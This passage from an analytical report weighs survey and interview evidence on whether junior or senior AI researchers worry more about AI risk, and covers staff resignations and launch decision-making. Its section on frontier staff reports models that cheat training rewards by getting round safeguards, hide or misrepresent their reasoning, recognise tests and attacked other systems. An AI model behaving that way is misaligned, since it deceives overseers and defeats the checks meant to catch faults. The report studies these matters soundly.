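| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |

The differences are small and mostly contradict the critics' prediction. People who had spent 20 years in their field were somewhat less likely than others to see a serious chance of disaster. The table understates the contrast with newcomers because its groups overlap. The median respondent had worked for five years in the area of AI they knew best. If about half had less than five years in their current field, the figure for them would be about 61% (2 × 57.8 − 54.4).

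Newcomers' higher estimates are not good evidence that they judge the danger better. Nobody knows the true probability, so a higher estimate may be less accurate. Newcomers also entered the field when talk of AI catastrophe was already common. Researchers who come to expect a disaster may quit the field, which would make the remaining veterans an unusually calm group even if experience tends to make people more worried. Grace and colleagues concluded only that seniority had little effect.

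An older survey of a narrower group had similar results. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But 23% of respondents both thought such a catastrophe plausible and expected their field to have a good effect in the future.

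Professors and senior managers made up 41% of respondents, so there were plenty of senior people to compare with the rest. Michael and colleagues calculated the correlation between membership of each demographic group and each answer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. None of the ten strongest correlations involved career position, and the weakest of those ten was 0.19. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers (0.19²), so career position can't have explained much more than that for any question.

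The UCL team tested whether people's written worries varied with their sex, sector and several of their opinions, but did not test for differences by career stage.

### Employer and specialism

Attitudes also differ only modestly between employers. Industry and academic respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave the same median probability, 5%, of an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics said AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train models on their work. "Industry" here includes any firm whose staff publish papers on AI, and only some of these researchers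 work at frontier developers.

Specialism makes a bigger difference. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or advanced training in machine learning. He compared safety researchers, academics and industry staff by how far they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
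|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

About 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Industry staff were the least likely to regard safety work as a waste of time, but also the most likely to think the risks are overstated. The sample included only about 18 industry staff and about ten safety researchers, so a few different respondents could have changed these averages noticeably.

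Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to give an intelligent system the same intermediate aims. A system built to make paper clips and one built to cure a disease would both do worse if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to avoid it. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

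The respondents least concerned about AI risk tended to be the least familiar with ideas such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, that would support the critics, though the sceptics' gap would be in specialised reading rather than age or work experience.

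Selection could explain much of the pattern. People who are already worried have a reason to read about safety, and some make it their career. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field himself was working. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23. Safety researchers made up about one in eleven respondents, and they rejected that claim so firmly that they alone could account for most of the correlation if they also knew the concept much better than everyone else. Field does not report the correlation without them.

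Field also tested whether a short text would change respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern, a clear explanation should have changed people's views more, though a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the subject. Field based his statements partly on interviews from 2022, in which Vael Gates put the standard arguments about AI risk to around 100 researchers and recorded their objections. Many sceptics in those interviews had therefore heard the arguments and rejected them.

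Thinking about AI risk shows a similar pattern to reading the literature on it. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median chance of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Another table in the survey shows a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had not. That table is hard to reconcile with a third, which gives a median of 5% for both groups, because a group's median must be above 10% if 71% of its members answer above 10%. The gap between 9% and 5% is safer to rely on, though Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

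### The people who did not reply

Most of the researchers these teams approached never answered. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire, 300 reply, and 180 of those (60%) are worried about AI. The true share of worried researchers among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 700 others is worried, to 88%, if all of them are. The answers alone can't narrow this range, and neither can a larger survey with the same response rate.

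The same calculation gives very wide ranges for the real surveys:

| Survey | Result among respondents | Share who took part | Possible share of everyone approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 58% give an extremely bad outcome at least 5% | 15% | 9% to 94% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 87% say benefits outweigh or balance risks | 4.3% | 4% to 99% |
| Field | 77% say researchers should be concerned | 10% | 8% to 98% |
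| Michael and colleagues | 36% find a catastrophe plausible | 5% | 2% to 97% |

For the last survey, which the organisers advertised openly, the final two columns refer to everyone who had published enough papers to qualify.

The extremes are very unlikely, because they require every nonrespondent to hold the same opinion. For the true share in the AI Impacts survey to be 30% instead of 58%, the share among nonrespondents would have to be 25%. A gap that large is possible if people's opinions affected whether they replied. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample.

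People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give very different estimates from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll that put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The questions and dates differed slightly, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

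Survey organisers sometimes deliberately select people who are interested in the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a September 2025 survey of 272 experts. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This is a sensible way to find informed opinions, but it excludes the newcomers whom the critics have in mind.

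Industry researchers are underrepresented among respondents, which is the most important gap for the dispute about frontier developers. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents. Industry and academic respondents gave similar answers, so giving industry more weight would barely change the results. But reweighting corrects the gap only if the industry researchers who replied think like those who did not, and staff at a secretive company may have particular reasons to ignore a stranger's questions about whether their work is dangerous.

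### How specialism can look like age

Even if everyone replied, a comparison of junior and senior staff could mislead. Imagine a company where 80% of safety staff and 30% of capabilities staff are worried about deployment risk, whatever their age. Among juniors, 20% do safety work. Among seniors, 40% do, perhaps because people move into it later in their careers. The share of each group who are worried is:

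- Juniors: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%
- Seniors: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

Senior staff are more worried overall, but a junior and a senior who do the same work are equally likely to worry. The overall difference therefore doesn't show that getting older makes staff more worried.

Specialism can also hide a real difference between juniors and seniors. Suppose juniors are less worried than seniors in both kinds of work, with 70% of junior safety staff and 20% of junior capabilities staff worried, but 60% of juniors do safety work. Then 50% of juniors are worried (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%), the same share as among seniors. The critics would be right about both departments, but the company-wide figures would show no difference. The small differences by seniority in the AI Impacts survey could hide a similar pattern, because its table does not separate researchers by specialism.

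Comparing only people who do the same kind of work, to control for differences between jobs, can also mislead. If experience makes some capabilities researchers worried and they move to the safety team as a result, comparisons within each team would miss part of the effect of experience. To avoid this, a company would need to survey the same people over several years and record who changed jobs and when.

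### Researchers at frontier developers

The closest thing to a survey of research staff at frontier developers is an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues spoke to 25 people about AI systems that can do AI research and so help build their successors. Seven interviewees worked as research scientists at frontier developers and four had done so in the past. The rest came mainly from universities and other companies.

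Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that regulators and the rest of society would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

The frontier researchers took the prospect of runaway AI progress more seriously than the academics did. All the frontier researchers said they regularly discussed it at work and were encouraged to do so. One said the company's leaders raised such worries themselves. Several academics described a culture of scepticism in which talking about runaway progress could damage a person's reputation. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

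This counts against the simplest form of the critics' claim, that people at frontier developers don't know about the dangers. They seem to have thought more about this hazard than their colleagues at universities. One participant attributed the difference to seeing rapid progress first-hand, including the failure of earlier arguments that AI would stall. Others mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the developers. Sceptics added that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

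The sample can't be used to estimate what percentage of any company's staff hold a particular view. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and ten of those came through recommendations or the interviewers' professional contacts. The interviewers sought people who had thought deeply about the subject, which helped them collect arguments but made the sample a poor guide to what a typical employee thinks. Field and colleagues list all eleven current and former frontier researchers as "research scientist", without age or tenure, so readers can't tell whether the younger ones were less concerned.

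Other sources on frontier staff cover different topics. Anthropic polled groups of 16 and 18 employees about what its models could do, and a separate survey of staff at several developers covered whether they could raise concerns. More than 1,300 frontier employees signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. That figure is a minimum for how many staff supported the letter, but those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen it.

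Participants in ten of the interviews predicted that the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release models capable of AI research. Participants in only three described commercial pressure to use such systems quickly as a danger in itself. Most participants talked at length about what the technology might do, but few connected this to the commercial pressure on when companies release it.

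## What staff at the leading developers say and do

By late 2026, some employees of frontier developers were linking the danger of their models to the pressure to sell them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

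They gave technical reasons. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A more capable model is better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round a safeguard. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes left out their real reasoning or misrepresented it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

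Several employees also said that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is the same complaint that critics make about young research staff. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security. These are statements of policy, so they don't show whether executives see the risk the way their staff do.

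The spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a fair objection to the idea, now under debate, of reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use, since the models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were internal.

Mills doesn't give the ages or jobs of the sources, some of whom work outside the two companies. If the companies had 2,000 research staff between them, two dozen people would be about 1% of that total. The claim that "many" employees share these doubts depends on what the sources hear from colleagues, and people probably hear about doubts mostly from colleagues who share their own. The report is good evidence that more than a few eccentrics are worried, but it can't show how common the worry is or whether younger staff feel it less.

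### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon is close to the kind of employee the critics have in mind. He was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and, for the last four months, Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, called him "relatively junior". In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and of "gambling with our lives".

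According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. In his account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make that decision alone.

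In a passage that the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist quoted, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race. If he is right, Anthropic's staff give enough weight to the severity of the risk but fail to act on it. This is one person's impression, after less than three years at one company and a few months at the other.

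Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise their value. Advertising is therefore a poor explanation for his warning, though some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to show how powerful their products are.

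Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that racing would eventually force it to cut corners in overseeing its models. His resignation therefore shows what he expected to happen, but it does not expose a bad release decision. His worry predated his job. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how a rogue AI could threaten humanity, while he was still at school. A former colleague, Will DePue, described him as a "normal researcher".

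Coxon's case shows that a young researcher with short tenure can know about a hazard, think it severe, treat it as his own concern and make some personal sacrifice to act on it, but not how many do. His warning was also about extinction, so it is weak evidence of how well he would have judged an ordinary fault, such as a chatbot that flatters distressed users.

Senior colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Gold and colleagues report that he later clarified in a post that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present models have little chance of gaining that much power. His estimate is about future models,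 so it does not conflict with judging a current one safe to release.

Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), citing CNN, reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure.

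Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders more about strategy than about the size of the danger. In a Q&A on X, he said that Anthropic had largely started the race to build AI that improves itself, and had justified this by calling the race inevitable. He thought its leaders were wrong to rule out a negotiated alternative between the United States and China. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report on the session, also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently told CNN that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology, and that this also makes disaster more likely.

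An invented example shows how the two views differ. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads the field and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company quits, the careless one leads and the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of leading, the risk is 15%, so staying is safer. But its presence may make everyone hurry. If the extra haste adds five percentage points whoever leads, the risk of staying is also 20% (the average of 15% and 25%), and with any more haste quitting would be safer. Amodei and Coxon could agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about how much haste Anthropic adds.

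### A veteran's warning

A far more experienced researcher reaches similar conclusions in the unsigned *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The author has worked on AI for over fifteen years, almost five of them at OpenAI. The author has a doctorate from Stanford and helped to develop Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, at Microsoft Research. At OpenAI, the author has done capabilities work on training models to reason step by step and to learn from less data.

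From long experience of AI research, the author at first expected language models to become an ordinary technology with clear limits, as mysterious new methods often had before. The author still thinks that language models learn much less efficiently than people do, but no longer believes that this limits the danger much.

The author's main argument is that models develop unintended goals during training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that being able to overpower humanity would give a model many new ways to achieve its goals. The author concludes that nobody should be confident that a powerful model would stay within its intended bounds once it realised that people could no longer constrain it.

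The argument depends mainly on the claim about unintended goals. As evidence, the author cites recent incidents in which groups of AI agents attacked computer systems and some agents sacrificed themselves for the benefit of the group. The author concedes that better security would have prevented the attacks, but argues that even someone who knew about every security mistake would not have predicted the agents' behaviour. A sceptic could accept all this and still expect better training to make such behaviour rare.

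The author replies that tests will soon be unable to show whether training has worked, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. For example, suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in 60% of tests if it believed they were real situations. If a dangerous model recognises none of the tests, it passes 40% of the time. A safe model always passes, so a pass lowers the testers' estimate from 50% to about 29%. If a dangerous model instead recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it passes 97% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 49%.

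If good behaviour in tests no longer counts as evidence of safety, no test result can reassure someone who accepts this argument. They would need other evidence, such as research into what happens inside a model while it works.

The author's description of the job supports part of the critics' case. The author calls AI research "largely a well-defined game", in which researchers try to improve a few proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for what they really want. A researcher can do this extremely well without thinking much about who will use the model. The author also believes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real responsibility for research that models increasingly carry out. On this account, the work itself narrows researchers' focus, and fifteen years of experience would not necessarily broaden it.

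### Earlier departures and the July letter

Staff at these companies have been leaving over safety for years. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI over safety and set up the new company in 2021, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter of warning, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*.

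Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, left in early 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter painfully short of specifics. Leike and Sharma both led safety teams, so their concern is weak evidence of what capabilities staff think. Coxon's case is more informative because much of a model's ability comes from pretraining.

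The largest collective statement was "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that more than 1,300 employees signed. Senior signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create that option. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the letter as a call to slow down, but in the passages it quotes, the signatories ask for the means to slow down if necessary. Signing did not commit anyone to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic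 both welcomed the letter, so a junior employee who signed it was agreeing with the company's leaders and probably took little personal risk. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than any one signature, though the letter is better evidence that concern is widespread.

### Why worried people keep building

Most of the people who share Coxon's fears have stayed. Jasmine Sun based her account of attitudes in the industry partly on private interviews. She told 80,000 Hours that she spoke for about an hour each with researchers at frontier developers, some of them friends and others strangers, and promised not to quote them. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them said they had no idea. She says most people she knows in the industry expect AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years, and that it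 is not unusual for researchers to see a 10% chance that it kills everybody.

Sun asked staff how they could go on building something they believed might do this. Many gave reasons she had found common across the industry, that the benefits would be worth it or that somebody would build it anyway. She thinks faith in the benefits is probably the most common motive. Some also gave more personal reasons. They said that a worried person can do some good from inside, for instance by making the product safer, or that they wanted a share of the money. Some believe that anyone who owns no part of an AI company will have no economic power once machines do most of the work, and they talk half-jokingly about escaping a "permanent underclass".

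Sun also met a few prominent people who didn't much mind whether humans stay in control. One told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to people next year. She does not think this view is common inside the companies.

Samuel Marks leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI models. Writing in a personal capacity in a post supporting Coxon, he attributed developers' persistence to commercial incentives and to the belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. The agreement between an outside writer and an insider is some evidence for these explanations, although both may be repeating what they heard in the same social circles.

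Money is the motive most likely to depend on age. Sun has talked to many young workers who chose an AI company because they feared ending up in the underclass, and a friend at Berkeley told her that about half of her doctoral cohort was graduating early to join one. A young person with no savings has more reason than a wealthy 55-year-old to take such a job, but can also expect to live with the results for longer, so youth does not clearly make people more willing to take risks.

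Motives like these can lead a company to do something that nearly all its staff oppose. Suppose 500 researchers would all prefer to delay a launch, and the company would have to delay it if 50 of them refused to work. If each expects only a handful of colleagues to refuse, each will expect to lose their job without changing anything by refusing, so nobody refuses and the launch goes ahead.

Self-selection can strengthen the effect, because the most worried people turn down jobs at the company or leave it, and those who remain may each know only part of what could go wrong. Financial incentives add to it. A company that cared only about its finances would consider bankruptcy as bad as destroying the world, so it would have no special reason to avoid destroying the world. Real companies care about other things too, and their employees have some leverage. Sun points out that very few people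 can do this research, which is why developers offer some of them pay packages of $100 million. If 50 of those people refused together, the company would have trouble replacing them.

Company leaders can feel as powerless as their employees do. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, warned that even a company that wants to act responsibly faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes them all to speed up. When members of the public told Coxon that they felt disempowered, he answered that he did too, and that he had resigned partly out of hopelessness about the future.

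### The less alarmed

Employees who think the alarm is overdone have little reason to resign or call a journalist, so their views mostly reach the public second-hand. The *Personal Statement* mentions people who play down the recent attacks by AI agents because basic precautions would have prevented them. It also says that many researchers accept that alignment is unsolved but expect better models to help solve it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic share this hope. They argue that more powerful models usually seem better at doing what users intend, but accept that the exceptions can be more serious. Someone who reasons this way knows about the hazard but disagrees about how likely it is.

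OpenAI's leaders differ in emphasis. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in October that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Every industry makes such trade-offs, but Altman was asking the whole world to accept the harm, including people who never agreed to the risk. In July, he had said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

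On 6 September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki's statement is compatible with that if "much longer" allows for one more model, but the phrase doesn't specify a time limit.

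That month the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He advised outsiders to judge all developers by verifiable behaviour and results. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, distrusts what companies say about safety because, he pointed out, OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Employees may sincerely fear the risks while their company lobbies against the rules they want.

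Some observers think the fear is sincere but misdirected. Albergotti (2026) argued in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who accept the warnings of extinction uncritically will miss nearer risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Their criticism suggests that staff may underappreciate deployment risks despite their warnings, because dread of extinction can distract them from everyday faults.

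### Seniority and age

The people who have spoken under their own names, or described their careers, are mostly senior:

| Person | Role | Age or experience reported | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | 27; three years in the industry | Resigned over the race to superintelligence |
| Author of the *Personal Statement on AI Risk* | Researcher, OpenAI | Over 15 years in AI | Thinks tests are losing their value |
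| Drake Thomas | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Not given | Would give up shares for better odds |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led a safety team, Anthropic | At the company since 2023 | Resigned with a general warning |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science, Anthropic | Not given | Puts extinction within a decade above 10% |
| Marks | Leads an oversight team, Anthropic | Not given | Says many staff want to slow down |
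| Aidan Clark | Vice-president of research, OpenAI | Not given | Unsure whether the pace is too fast |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Not given | Thinks full speed will soon be irresponsible |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Not given | Thinks the benefits justify some harm |

The reports on these warnings give only Coxon's age, so readers cannot use them to compare young and old staff. Most of these people also hold more senior posts than the young researchers the critics describe.

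Marks makes the only direct claim about seniority, writing that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports the critics, who would expect the least experienced staff to worry least. It differs from the surveys of AI researchers in general, in which seniority made little difference and long-serving researchers were slightly less worried. Marks gives no figures, and the pattern could have causes other than experience. Senior staff may see the results of unreleased models first, and they may feel freer to admit that they are worried.

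Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so differences in concern between its senior and junior staff may reflect when they were hired. Suppose 90% of the first hundred recruits were worried about AI when they joined, compared with 50% of later ones. If the early recruits now hold most of the senior jobs, senior staff will be more worried than junior staff even if nobody's opinion has changed since they were hired.

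Departures further distort the evidence of what staff think. In a hypothetical team of 100 people, 40 are worried. Over a year, half of the worried people and 10% of the others leave. A journalist who interviewed all 26 leavers would find that 77% were worried, but only 27% of the 74 who stayed would be. The share of worried staff would have fallen from 40% to 27% without anyone changing their mind.

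Marks's claim also seems to conflict with what employees told Mills, that executives were out of touch. Coxon offers one way to reconcile the two. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Junior staff who hear only the public version could easily conclude that their leaders don't understand the danger. They could also conclude this from seeing a launch go ahead, even if the executives had understood the risk and accepted it.

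## Why staff who see a risk may not change a decision

A launch may go ahead despite a known fault because nobody passed on the warning, or because executives heard it and launched anyway. Teaching staff to speak up would help in the first case but do little in the second. The judgement of research staff affects what companies deploy only if what they notice reaches the decision-makers and changes their minds. Critics assume that this happens, but the senior researcher who thought young staff lacked practice in corporate politics believed that such warnings often do not reach the decision-makers.

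### From noticing to deciding

Suppose that a week before a launch, a tester is posing as a teenager in conversations with the new model. In three of 400 conversations, the model explains how to hide an eating disorder from parents. For this to change the launch, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the three conversations. Junior staff have an advantage here if they are the ones who read transcripts, while a vice-president sees an average score.
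2. That person judges the problem worth raising. A newcomer may assume that everybody already knows. A veteran has a better idea of how unusual the result is, but may have got used to results like it.
3. They find a channel. Tenure probably helps most at this step, because somebody has to know who runs the launch review and that its agenda closes on Thursday.
4. Someone with authority listens and understands. Rank and reputation help, since a busy manager has to choose which warnings to read closely.
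5. The warning outweighs the reasons for launching on time. Only a few people can make that decision, and most senior researchers are not among them.

If a warning depended on five steps, from testers noticing a fault to executives acting on it, and each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the launch would change 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If executives acted on only 10% of the warnings that reached them, that chance would fall to about 4%. Training testers to notice every fault would then raise it only to about 5%, whereas making executives five times as likely to act would raise it to about 20%.

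More people also have a chance to notice and report a risk than to decide what to do about it. If ten people read the transcripts and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. The real chance is lower, because colleagues take cues from each other's silence. But any reports may all go to the same executive, so adding testers does little to change the outcome if this executive is inclined to reject the warning.

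### The Challenger estimates

NASA's managers had warnings before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in almost 300 years of daily launches. The shuttle's eventual record was much closer to the engineers' figure.

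The engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail:

| Source of estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

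Rocketdyne's engineers gave a risk estimate closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of the engineers at Marshall, so a manager who wanted reassurance could have found an engineer to provide it. The Marshall engineers reported to NASA's managers, whose estimate was more than 300 times lower than theirs.

Feynman roughly estimated the risk from the shuttle engines' record. In about 250,000 seconds of operation, they had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, including three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known, unfixed faults. NASA's managers could have done the same calculation, but officials instead argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of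 success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Officials also treated a warning as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a new bridge's beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. An AI developer would make the same mistake if nobody had expected its model to hide errors, but it took comfort because the model hid them in only a third as many tests as the policy allows.

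Before the launch, engineers warned that a failure of the seals could cost lives. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reports that managers understood the concern but waived it, as they had done before without consequences. The warning had passed the first four steps and failed at the fifth. Even if the engineers had been more senior, the managers would still have made the decision.

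### Pilots who speak up

The standard examples of juniors who keep quiet come from aviation. Just before an airliner crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, killing 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it. The GAO, which audits the US government's work, described the crash in a review of 169 accidents involving major airlines. In about 15 of them, the GAO found that pilots had not properly used crew resource management, teamwork training that teaches junior crew to question captains and captains to listen.

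The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, studied 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew made mistakes. In 84% of them, crew members had not adequately monitored or challenged each other. Studying only accidents of this kind makes failures to challenge look more common.

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crews had nevertheless voiced a safety concern in all but two. Both findings can be true because a first officer can speak up without challenging the captain, for example by worrying aloud about the weather but letting a wrong order pass.

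Earlier research, much of it using imagined or simulated dangers, suggested that people raise only about 44% of their concerns. Fear of death probably explains much of why people speak up more when the danger is real and life-threatening. Launching a model does not put AI researchers in immediate physical danger, so the 44% figure may be a better guide to how they behave.

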